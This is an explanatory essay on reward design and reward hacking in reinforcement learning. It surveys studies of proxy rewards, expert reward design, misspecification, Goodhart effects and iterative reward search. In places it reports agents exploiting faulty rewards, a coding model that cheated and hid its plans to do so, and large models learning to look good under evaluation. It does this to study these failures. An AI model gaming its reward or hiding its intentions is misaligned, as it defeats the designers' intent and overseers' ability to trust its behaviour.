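In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when a stronger guarantee holds, namely that raising the return under a proxy (the reward the agent trains on) can never lower the true return. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists. Two reward functions can still be unhackable if one treats as equal two policies that the other distinguishes.

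Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which has a higher true reward.

If the robot in that example could also choose rooms at random, the guarantee would almost disappear. The main theorem is that, in every finite environment, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

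The theorem holds because returns are linear in visits. Each policy inside the triangle lies on one line of equal true return and one line of equal proxy return. If the lines cross, they divide the area around the policy into four regions, and in one of these the proxy return is higher and the true return lower. Policies fill that whole area, so some policy lies in that region. This can be avoided only if the lines coincide everywhere, in which case the two functions rank policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. With more dimensions, flat slices replace the lines.

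This is a very strict standard. Suppose the stairwell is beside the robot's dock and the charging bonus is 0.005, small enough that delivering is optimal. A policy that rolls with probability 0.1 and otherwise falls down the stairs has a true return of 0.091, while staying forever has a true return of 0. The proxy reverses their order, giving them 0.091 and 0.5. The two reward functions are therefore hackable, even though the same policy is best under both and nobody wants either of the policies they rank differently.

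The problem remains even if we consider only good policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* extends the theorem to any set of policies that has some volume, which includes all policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy return and all nearly deterministic policies. Near the best policy, policies can still vary in every direction the environment allows, so some reversals remain. These may be very small, and the theorem doesn't measure their size.

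If a set of policies is finite and at least two of them differ in their visits, then for any reward function there is a second one that is unhackable with the first, ranks the policies differently and doesn't make them all equal. The designer can find one by gradually turning the first reward function's direction towards one that would reverse some pair of policies. A pair has to tie before it reverses, so the designer can stop at the first tie. This fails in an infinite set with volume because, however small the turn, some pairs are close enough to a tie that it reverses them.

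The deterministic policies form a finite set. The robot with the stairwell has three, and with a bonus of 0.005 the proxy ranks delivering first, staying second and falling last. The true reward also ranks delivering first but ties the other two, so the proxy is unhackable over these three policies. With a bonus of 0.01, the proxy ranks staying first and is hackable. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so the one the designer wrote may still be hackable.

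Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. The claim about safety goes further than their theorem, which doesn't establish whether training will encounter two policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, or how much true return it would lose. They concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also point out that the definition covers policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find and which would often do no harm.

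A later paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), uses a weaker condition. It requires the proxy to be unhackable over only two policies, the one that is optimal for the repaired proxy and a reference policy that the designer already has. If this condition holds and the new policy has a higher proxy return than the reference policy, then its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's, though it may still not be the best policy.

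## Can experts foresee what their reward functions will produce?

In 2023 Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to design a reward function for a very small grid. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. More than half submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts of the grid.

### The experiment

The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' grid of food and water, where the agent can't eat while thirsty and thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. The agent was hungry unless it had just eaten, and the task metric was again the number of steps without hunger. Each run lasted 200 steps. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four one.

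Each participant chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm, the discount factor γ and other training settings. They had about an hour to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. They could watch the agents and see plots of the task metric, the return and where the agent spent its time. They then submitted their best combination of rewards and training settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received an extra $10.

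Ninety-seven percent of participants shaped their rewards, although none of them needed to. The task metric itself works as a reward function, and every available algorithm could learn from it.

To check a submission, the researchers used value iteration to compute a nearly optimal policy for the participant's rewards and γ, and another for the task metric with γ = 0.99. If both policies scored the same on the task metric over 100 test runs, the researchers counted the reward function as valid for that layout. Because the test involves no learning, a reward function that fails it has the wrong best policy, at least with the participant's γ, and a better training algorithm would not help.

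Of the 30 reward functions, 25 (83 percent) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47 percent) were valid when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 participants had written rewards that were valid in one layout but not in another. They knew that the corners were random, and each new agent they trained got a new layout. But only a third of the layouts have food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing such a layout.

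### Two rewards that favour drinking

Booth and colleagues identify participants by number. The table compares the rewards of participants P25 and P23 with the task metric.

| State | Task metric | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

P25 explained the rewards while choosing them. The maximum went to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which P25 considered best, and −1 went to being both, which P25 considered worst. In between, P25 ranked being only hungry above being only thirsty. Each comparison sounds reasonable, but the optimal policy for these rewards is to drink forever.

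In the widest layout of the four-by-four grid, food and water are nine moves apart. If we ignore discounting and assume the agent never becomes thirsty while it keeps drinking, it receives 0.3 on every step by staying at the water. If it walks to the food and arrives before thirst returns, it can eat for 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 steps on average. Each of these steps gives 1.0, or 0.7 more than drinking, for a total gain of 6.3. The agent then walks nine moves back to the water, hungry and thirsty, at −1.0 per step. Each move gives 1.3 less than drinking, for a total loss of 11.7.

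Even a successful trip therefore leaves the agent with at least 5.4 less reward than staying at the water. About 61 percent of trips fail because thirst returns before the agent can eat. Discounting with γ = 0.99 shrinks the reward figures slightly but doesn't change the result. The task metric, by contrast, neither rewards drinking nor penalizes thirst, so under it the agent always has a reason to go and eat.

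P23's rewards are closer to working. Eating gives 0.5 more per step than drinking, so a meal gains 4.5. Each step of the walk back gives 0.55 less than drinking, so the walk loses 1.65 if the water is three moves away and 4.95 if it is nine. A successful trip therefore gains 2.85 at the shorter distance and loses 0.45 at the longer one. Using value iteration, Booth and colleagues also found that the reward function is valid when the corners are adjacent, but that at the longest distance the agent stays hungry but not thirsty.

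During the session, participant P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would rather collect rewards at the water than look for food. Yet the reward function reported for P23 gives that state a reward of 0.5. A designer who knows that rewards accumulate still needs to estimate how often the agent will visit a state to judge how large its reward can safely be. Here, the number of visits depends on the distance between food and water.

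Booth and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that 83 percent of participants had set rewards by ranking how good each state was, while only 30 percent had mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. They call the first approach myopic and consider it the main cause of the invalid reward functions. They base this on the transcripts, not on a comparison of failure rates. Ranking states doesn't always lead to failure, since about 25 participants did it and only 16 reward functions failed.

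The study has limits. It covers one small task, and the participants were mostly students: 17 doctoral, 5 master's and 7 undergraduate, plus one postdoctoral researcher. They had an hour, whereas a professional might have months, but real tasks have far more states and seldom come with an exact task metric. Participants also didn't have to predict the optimal policy before training, so the study measures foresight only indirectly, through what they were willing to submit.

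There is some evidence that practitioners have similar trouble. The same researchers ran a separate survey of 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, and 7 had changed it after seeing the agent exploit a loophole. Published reward functions for self-driving cars contain comparable mistakes.

### A valid reward function can still be hard to learn from

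A reward function can have the right optimal policy and still lead to poor results, because the agent learns too slowly or not at all. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the same task, after removing some that obviously favoured endless drinking. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience. They then added up the task metric over all 2,000 training episodes, so an agent that found the right policy late scored badly.

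They ranked the reward functions by this score, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.07. Ignoring ties, the two rankings would agree on which of two randomly chosen reward functions was better about 53.5 percent of the time.

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.8 cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to 5, which can change both the optimal policy and the speed of learning, so this result mixes two effects. Another comparison separates these effects by varying the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates but doesn't affect which policy is optimal. When the learning rate changed from 0.25 to 0.05, the correlation between the rankings was still only 0.11.

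Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers took 107 reward functions that participants had tried and that were valid in the easier layouts, and trained agents on them with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 hunger-free steps out of a million, while A2C agents averaged 107. The researchers had picked this example because the gap was so large, and in 30 further runs it shrank to roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000.

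Some reward functions did well in several settings. The best one for γ = 0.99 gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not, whatever its thirst. This is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. Every run lasts 200 steps, so lowering all the rewards by the same amount doesn't favour any policy. In 1,000 further runs at each of γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, this reward function scored higher than the ones that had originally come first there. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the task metric. Shaping did help in one setting, the higher learning rate, where the best shaped reward function averaged about 77,000 steps free of hunger, against 54,000 for the rescaled task metric.

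Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it suits one training setup but does worse than an alternative across others. They checked 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. For 15 of them (68 percent), an earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice with at least one of the three neural-network algorithms. For example, participant P20 tried a reward function that averaged 138,092 steps free of hunger with DDQN, then submitted one that averaged 1,031.

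That criterion is broad, because an earlier attempt only had to beat the participant's choice with one algorithm, by as little as four steps per 200-step run. The test also replaced participants' algorithms and settings with standard ones, so P20's choice may have worked well in the setup P20 was using. When the researchers instead compared averages across all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46 percent) had overfitted.

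### Rewards as messages

Experts know that the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards, yet they choose rewards as though each were a separate judgement. One possible reason is that people use rewards to communicate. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked members of the public to train virtual dogs. Each dog had to follow a path to a house on a grid of nine tiles without stepping into a garden. Participants responded to each step on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

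If the dog takes the feedback as a message, it can learn where to go from a treat for each correct step. But a dog that wants as many treats as possible can walk back and forth along the path forever, like the agent in Klassen's row of four positions. In the first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave feedback that contained at least one such loop. One loop, which followed the path for three steps and returned through the garden, earned the dog an average total of +1.20.

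The participants might have misjudged how a dog weighs a scolding against praise, so Ho and colleagues asked them whether the dog would prefer various mixtures of the two to nothing. They counted a loop through the garden only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would enjoy it. People produced loops about equally often whether the scale ran from shocks to biscuits or from harsh scolding to strong praise.

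In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs that learned from the feedback. Some dogs ran algorithms that inferred which behaviour the teacher wanted, and people taught them the whole task. Others ran algorithms that maximised reward. These dogs learned to stay on the path but didn't reliably enter the house, because they kept collecting treats along the way, and their teachers didn't respond by cutting those treats. The task was teachable, since a simulated teacher that rewarded entering the house and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards succeeded with every algorithm.

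People reduced their rewards once a dog had mastered the task. After a pre-programmed dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the average total reward for the garden loop had fallen to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, although correct steps still earned some reward. A human teacher can phase out rewards like this, but an ordinary reward function stays fixed throughout training.

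*Punishment* reports a related result about how people treat each other. Participants expected that a punishment that carried a message but cost the offender nothing would work as well as one that imposed a cost.

Extending the findings about dog trainers to reward designers is an inference, since Ho and colleagues' participants weren't experts and hadn't been told how the dogs learned. But P25's explanation does read as if P25 were telling an agent which states are good and expecting it to work out the rest. Knox, one of Booth's co-authors, asks in his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* whether the word "reward" is harming reward design. Some other fields use the corresponding term "cost", which might more readily remind people that the values get added up.

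### Rewards as values

Another explanation comes from studies of how people compare short stretches of behaviour. Algorithms that learn rewards from such comparisons usually assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the stretch with the lower regret, meaning the one that gives up less of the return an optimal agent could have expected. When the outcome of every action is certain, and without discounting,

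regret = V⋆(start) − [sum of rewards + V⋆(end)]

Suppose two agents each receive −1 per step until they reach a goal five steps away. One takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps directly away from it. Both collect −2, so an observer who only summed rewards would have no preference between them. The first agent ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first agent's steps.

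The sum of rewards can also be higher for the worse behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first car has the higher sum because only the second has touched the wall. The second has lower regret because it has ended up somewhere safe.

Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed rewards did. Reward functions learned under the regret model also tended to produce better policies. The model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which Knox and colleagues note is less likely in fields where people lack expertise. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds that a third model, based on the change in expected return over a stretch of behaviour, also fits human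 preferences better than summed rewards.

This suggests that people who seem to ignore the future may be counting it twice. P25 judged being free of thirst better than being free of hunger. This is right as a statement about values, because at the food, a hungry agent that isn't thirsty can eat at once, while a thirsty one first has to walk to the water and back. But the task metric gives the hungry agent 0 and the thirsty one 1. Being free of thirst is valuable only because it lets the agent eat, and the algorithm already includes those later meals when it computes Q-values. P25's reward of 0.3 also rewards the agent for those meals in advance, on every step, whether or not it ever eats. This is the same conflation of reward and value that Marklund and colleagues analysed, here in a reward function written by hand.

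This reading of P25 is a conjecture, because Knox and colleagues tested people who compared behaviour, not people who wrote rewards. P25's four numbers also fit the communication account, in which designers write messages and an algorithm would have to infer which behaviour they had in mind. If designers write values, as this reading suggests, an algorithm might be able to use their numbers as values.

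## Which errors does training reveal, and which does it hide?

With b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the optimal policy for the delivery robot is to stay at its dock forever. A designer who trains the robot may still see it deliver parcels, because training can fail to find the optimal policy. A weak learner can therefore behave better than a strong one when the optimal policy is bad.

Suppose the robot stays with probability p on each step at the dock, and training changes only p. It starts at p = 0.5, so the robot waits one step on average before leaving. A policy-gradient method repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Here, each update adds this amount to the log-odds of staying, ln(p/(1 − p)):

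0.000865 · p(1 − p)/(1 − 0.99p)²

The number 0.000865 is the gain from one more discounted stay, which is the 0.01 bonus minus the 0.009135 lost by delaying the parcel. The rest of the expression is the rate at which discounted stays increase with the log-odds.

| Updates | Average wait at the dock (steps) | Return under the designer's rewards | Return from the parcel alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.914 | 0.904 |
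| 1,000 | 6 | 0.918 | 0.863 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.995 | 0.057 |
| 2,000 | 5,600 | 0.998 | 0.016 |

After 1,000 updates, the robot waits for about six steps and then delivers. A designer who stopped training there would have little reason to suspect the bonus, but 500 updates later the robot hardly ever leaves. She couldn't see the problem in her return figure, because it only goes up. Real training also has to estimate the slope from sample runs. The slope starts at about 0.00085, so noise could easily exceed it and hide the error for longer.

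### Better agents, worse behaviour

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do worse under a faulty reward. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a road, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They chose true rewards for these tasks and wrote nine faulty proxies. Four proxies gave some consideration the wrong weight, four measured something different from the true reward, and one measured traffic speed only near a merge.

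Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy and scored them by the true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of these cases the drop was sudden. Above a certain size the agent behaved differently, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

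In one traffic task, the true reward was higher for shorter commutes, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. The agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. Agents with smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second, and a merging car would bring the speed of all 21 to 28. If it stops instead, the average is 600/21, or about 28.6, so stopping earns a higher proxy reward. But the average commute gets much longer, because the passengers on the ramp are stuck.

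The researchers also varied capability in other ways. When the cars could control their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave smooth flying too little weight, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually agree would not have exposed most of these faults. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs, both for agents less than 1 percent of the way through training and for fully trained ones. In their tests, only the proxy for average speed correlated negatively with the true reward. In other cases, the true reward fell even though the correlation was strongly positive.

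They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. For the average-speed proxy, the trusted policy had a single hidden layer of four units. Each detector was scored on how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do 50 percent of the time. The best score on any task was 88.9 percent, but each of the three detectors in the main comparison scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks.

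Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Some of the drops also depend on their choice of true reward. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. They measured the true reward by the cost to a poorer patient, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, a larger network's treatment costs more overall if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units of insulin for each emergency visit it avoids. A patient who cared only about health would still prefer the larger network.

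The traffic result doesn't depend on a choice like that, since nobody wants cars to stop on the ramp. Good behaviour from a small agent is therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound. Extrapolating from a series of small agents is also unreliable, because the behaviour can change abruptly at a size nobody has tried.

### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern with the geometry of discounted visits. They study Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, an optimiser starts from a policy inside the polytope of achievable visits and moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the optimiser reaches a wall of the polytope, it has to turn and follow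 the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy return, and that direction may lower the true return.

The delivery robot with the stairwell shows this on its triangular graph of discounted stays, x, and discounted deliveries, y. The true return is y and the proxy return is 0.01x + y. A robot that stays, rolls or falls with equal probability starts at about (0.50, 0.45). The proxy return rises fastest in a direction almost straight up the graph, so the optimiser first learns to stop falling down the stairs. This raises the true return from 0.45 to 0.91, where the path meets the edge between delivering and staying. Moving along this edge towards staying raises the proxy return from 0.914 to 1.00 but lowers the true return to zero.

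The true return can start to fall at a wall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the wall. On the robot's graph, these angles are 0.57 and 0.05 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues measure angles in the full space of visits, where the numbers would differ. They show that the angle to the perpendicular shrinks from one wall to the next along the path, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues. A smaller angle between the rewards makes a fall less likely, but half a degree can be enough when one edge is very long, as with the robot.

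To see how common such drops are, they randomly generated small environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They paired true rewards with proxies at various distances and computed policies under increasing optimisation. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The rewards were random and any drop counted, however small, so this figure doesn't measure how often rewards that people design fail.

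The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training if the designer knows that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most θ. She should stop when the proxy return gained per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. For the robot, θ is 0.57° and the length is about 1, so the threshold is about 0.01. The gain is about 1 per unit on the way up and 0.0009 along the edge, so training stops at the edge, with a true return of 0.91.

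The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it often stops training while the true return is still rising, because it has to guard against every reward within the angle θ. The average loss of true return was between 10 and 44 percent, depending on the environment. The rule also protects the designer only if θ is large enough, so she needs to know how wrong her reward might be. If the robot's designer believed that her reward was within 0.04 degrees of the true one, training would continue until the robot stayed at its dock.

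### Does the optimal policy predict what an agent learns?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that researchers shouldn't assume trained agents will try to maximise reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment. In these methods, a reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever makes the robot put rubbish in bins. Even if the robot later works out that the button produces the reward, it has never been rewarded for pressing the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to do so.

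Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm finds the optimal policy, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in practice. Value iteration takes account of even a distant reward, but an agent that learns from experience has to come across the reward first. He compares this to how a person who never tries drugs doesn't become addicted to them, however rewarding they would be.

For example, suppose a keypad at the robot's dock gives a reward of 1,000 for one particular sequence of 30 presses on two keys. The optimal policy is to enter the code. A robot that presses keys at random has about a one in a billion chance of entering it on each attempt, so it would probably never find the code in training. The designer would see a robot that delivers parcels, despite the large error in the reward function.

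This argument doesn't help with the charging bonus. Even an untrained robot stays at the dock half the time, receives the bonus and becomes more likely to stay. It can learn this without having reward as a goal. OpenAI's circling boat and Pan and colleagues' stopped cars can be explained in the same way, as behaviour that agents came across and training reinforced. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" more narrowly, as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

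Even the narrower claim is disputed. The first commenter on the post agrees that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers, but notes that researchers typically use gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

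Turner's argument shows that a bad optimal policy is cause for concern, but that an agent won't necessarily learn it. To predict what the agent will learn, a designer also has to consider which behaviours it will try, how often, and how training will affect them.

### Errors that policy-gradient training ignores

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out part of the answer for language models. Their model has one prompt, a finite list of possible outputs and a policy that gives each output a probability. In the simplest case, training pushes up an output's score, and with it usually its probability, at the rate

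(its current probability) × (its reward − the current average reward)

Two kinds of error therefore do little harm. An output whose faulty reward is still below the initial average usually doesn't gain probability, so exactly how low that reward is rarely matters, unless the output is actually the best one. An output that starts with a very low probability also has little influence, because its push is multiplied by its probability. This is true even when training uses exact gradients, which don't depend on the output being sampled.

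The guarantee for rare outputs weakens as training goes on. The highest starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time, by a factor of at least 22,000 per unit of time if the model's features have length 1. The code on the robot's keypad could be harmless in a short training run but matter in a longer one, or for a different agent that starts out more likely to enter it.

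Some errors can even help, because training on the true reward can stall. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.01, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push on the mediocre output is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the push on the best output is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, so the mediocre output gains about 17 times as fast. Once it dominates, the average is close to 0.8, and training stalls because the best output has only a small advantage and a tiny probability.

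Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1. The average falls to −0.98, the push on the mediocre output becomes slightly negative, and training favours only the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

An error is harmful if it gives a bad output a higher reward than the best output, because training may then settle on the bad one. Giving a bad output a middling reward can also be harmful. The best output still has the highest reward, so the optimal policy is correct, but training can stall on the bad output. A designer who checked only the optimal policy would miss this error.

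The theory leaves out a lot, including neural networks, sampling noise and interactions between prompts. To test its practical value, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 learned reward functions each. They then adjusted the usual measure of a reward function's accuracy to ignore mistakes that are harmless according to the theory. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward functions would improve a language model most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The categories explain why some errors don't matter, but they don't yet let a designer reliably predict the result of training.

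The charging bonus falls outside both harmless categories, because the robot stays often from the start and gains by it.

### Does repeated trial find the errors?

If designers can't predict which errors will matter, they can use trial and error, which language models have made easy enough to repeat many times. Eureka, a system from 2023, prompts a language model with a description of the task and the environment's source code to write a batch of reward functions as programs. It trains an agent on each program and keeps the one whose agent scores best on the task. It then gives the language model a record of how each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. In one run, eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button produced success rates from 0 to 89 percent.

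Eureka needs a numerical score for the task, but RDA, a 2026 system, does not. RDA uses a model that can interpret images to divide the task into smaller steps and rate frames from a video of each trained agent. The model's comments then guide revisions to the reward.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compares such systems using a benchmark called BIRD. The researchers ran Eureka, RDA and four other methods on simulated robots, with the same language model writing every reward. Each search trained 40 agents, in five rounds of eight rewards, except for one method that trained only four agents. A method called REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on humanoid robots. The researchers found no other consistent differences between the methods.

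They also tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- keeping the version of each agent that earned the highest return under its own reward during training

A small search over combinations of simple choices then produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall.

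Repeated trial clearly improves the trained agents, but it doesn't necessarily correct the rewards. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's reference reward, which the language model couldn't see. Their measure is 0 if two reward functions have the same optimal policies, and about 0.7 if they are unrelated. For four methods on ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the reference didn't produce noticeably better agents. The search finds rewards that work well with a particular learner and amount of training, which is also how hand-tuned rewards become overfitted.

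A stronger learner doesn't necessarily make the trials more informative. The BIRD researchers used a modest one for the robot-arm tasks because a stronger learner solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results, because the two cases involve different kinds of error. If a reward has the right optimal policy but is hard to learn from, a stronger learner can hide the problem by succeeding anyway. A stronger learner is more likely to expose a reward whose optimal policy is wrong. A designer can't tell from one agent's failure which kind of error she has.

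### When the score is wrong too

A search can correct only errors that lower the score it uses to compare rewards. For the humanoid and assistive robots, the BIRD methods with access to a score used the reference reward to rank candidates, so any fault in that reward carried over into the search.

Two of the researchers rated whether the trained agents in 257 video clips completed the task and did so naturally. The clips included 67 of humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of these humanoids earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward. Since these two policies involved no training, the fault must lie in the reference reward, which favours an upright or low posture and a target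 speed but doesn't require steps.

An unnatural gait may not matter if the designer only wants the robot to arrive. The assistive robots had a more serious fault. One policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A video doesn't show force, so someone watching could easily have approved of this policy.

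The human raters' judgements of whether a task was complete agreed fairly well with the benchmark's score on robot-arm tasks (rank correlation 0.78), but much less well for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). A language model that judged the same videos was least accurate on the policies with the highest scores, where its error was almost twice that of the raters, so a search that relies on such a judge gets its least accurate feedback on those policies.

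This is a small study, and both raters co-authored the paper. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. They agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings, so most successful policies were not strange. The hopping policy and the measured force are stronger evidence, because neither depends on the raters' taste.

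Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also settle for part of a reward. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting its response with a verb, and gave it 0.5 for each instruction it followed. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, training sometimes taught it only that one, whereas a reward of 1 for following both and 0 otherwise could teach it both. The optimal policy under the partial reward was still to follow both instructions, so the model wasn't cheating. By contrast, OpenAI's coding model did exploit its reward, and it learned to hide its plans to cheat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this kind of failure as typical of large models, which rarely fail at a task outright and instead learn to look good under evaluation.

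## Can a reward function be checked before training?

A designer can check a reward function without training an agent on it. She can calculate the returns of example runs she describes, or measure how often the rewards agree with a person's ranking of runs. She can also measure its distance from a reward function she already trusts, or solve a small version of the task exactly. Each check would catch the delivery robot's charging bonus only in some circumstances.

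### Comparing runs by hand

A return is the sum of the rewards in a run, so a designer can calculate it for any run she can describe. To check a reward function before training, she can pick two runs where everyone agrees which is better and see whether the better one has the higher return. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues did this for published reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely. They could estimate the returns for nine of the ten, and seven of those nine reward functions gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

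In one of the seven, the car receives a reward every tenth of a second equal to its speed in metres per second minus 0.1, and a collision subtracts 10. At 5 metres per second, the car makes up for the collision penalty in about a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that crashing halfway through a 125-metre trip returns 601.5, while staying parked until the time limit returns −50. The collision penalty would have to be above 660 for staying parked to return more than crashing.

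Arriving safely returns 1,225, so a car that can drive safely does best under these rewards by arriving, not by crashing on purpose. The wrong order matters when the car can't count on arriving safely, for example in a storm, when it should stay parked.

The comparison is one of eight sanity checks in the paper. Another is to look for reward shaping, which was clearly present in 13 of the 19 papers. Examples include rewards for overtaking or keeping to the middle of the lane, and penalties for changing lanes. Such a penalty would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers examined closely, and none of these eight separated the shaping from the task's own reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

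Other checks look for loopholes that trained agents exploit, outcomes that the rewards leave out, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes that they count twice. The remaining two checks look for warning signs in the process, namely trial-and-error design and incomplete reporting. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards used trial and error, and only one of the ten papers fully stated its rewards, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

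### How safe does the car have to be?

Two reward functions did rank staying parked above crashing. To test these further, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. They looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a car's return is 10 for arriving, −5 for staying parked and −10 for crashing halfway. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when 10p − 10(1 − p) = −5. This gives p = 0.25, or one safe trip for every three crashes. If a trip is 1 km long, the car drives a third of a kilometre on safe trips for each crash, plus half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash, which makes 0.83 km per collision. A car that averages more than this between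 collisions gets a higher expected return by driving than by staying parked.

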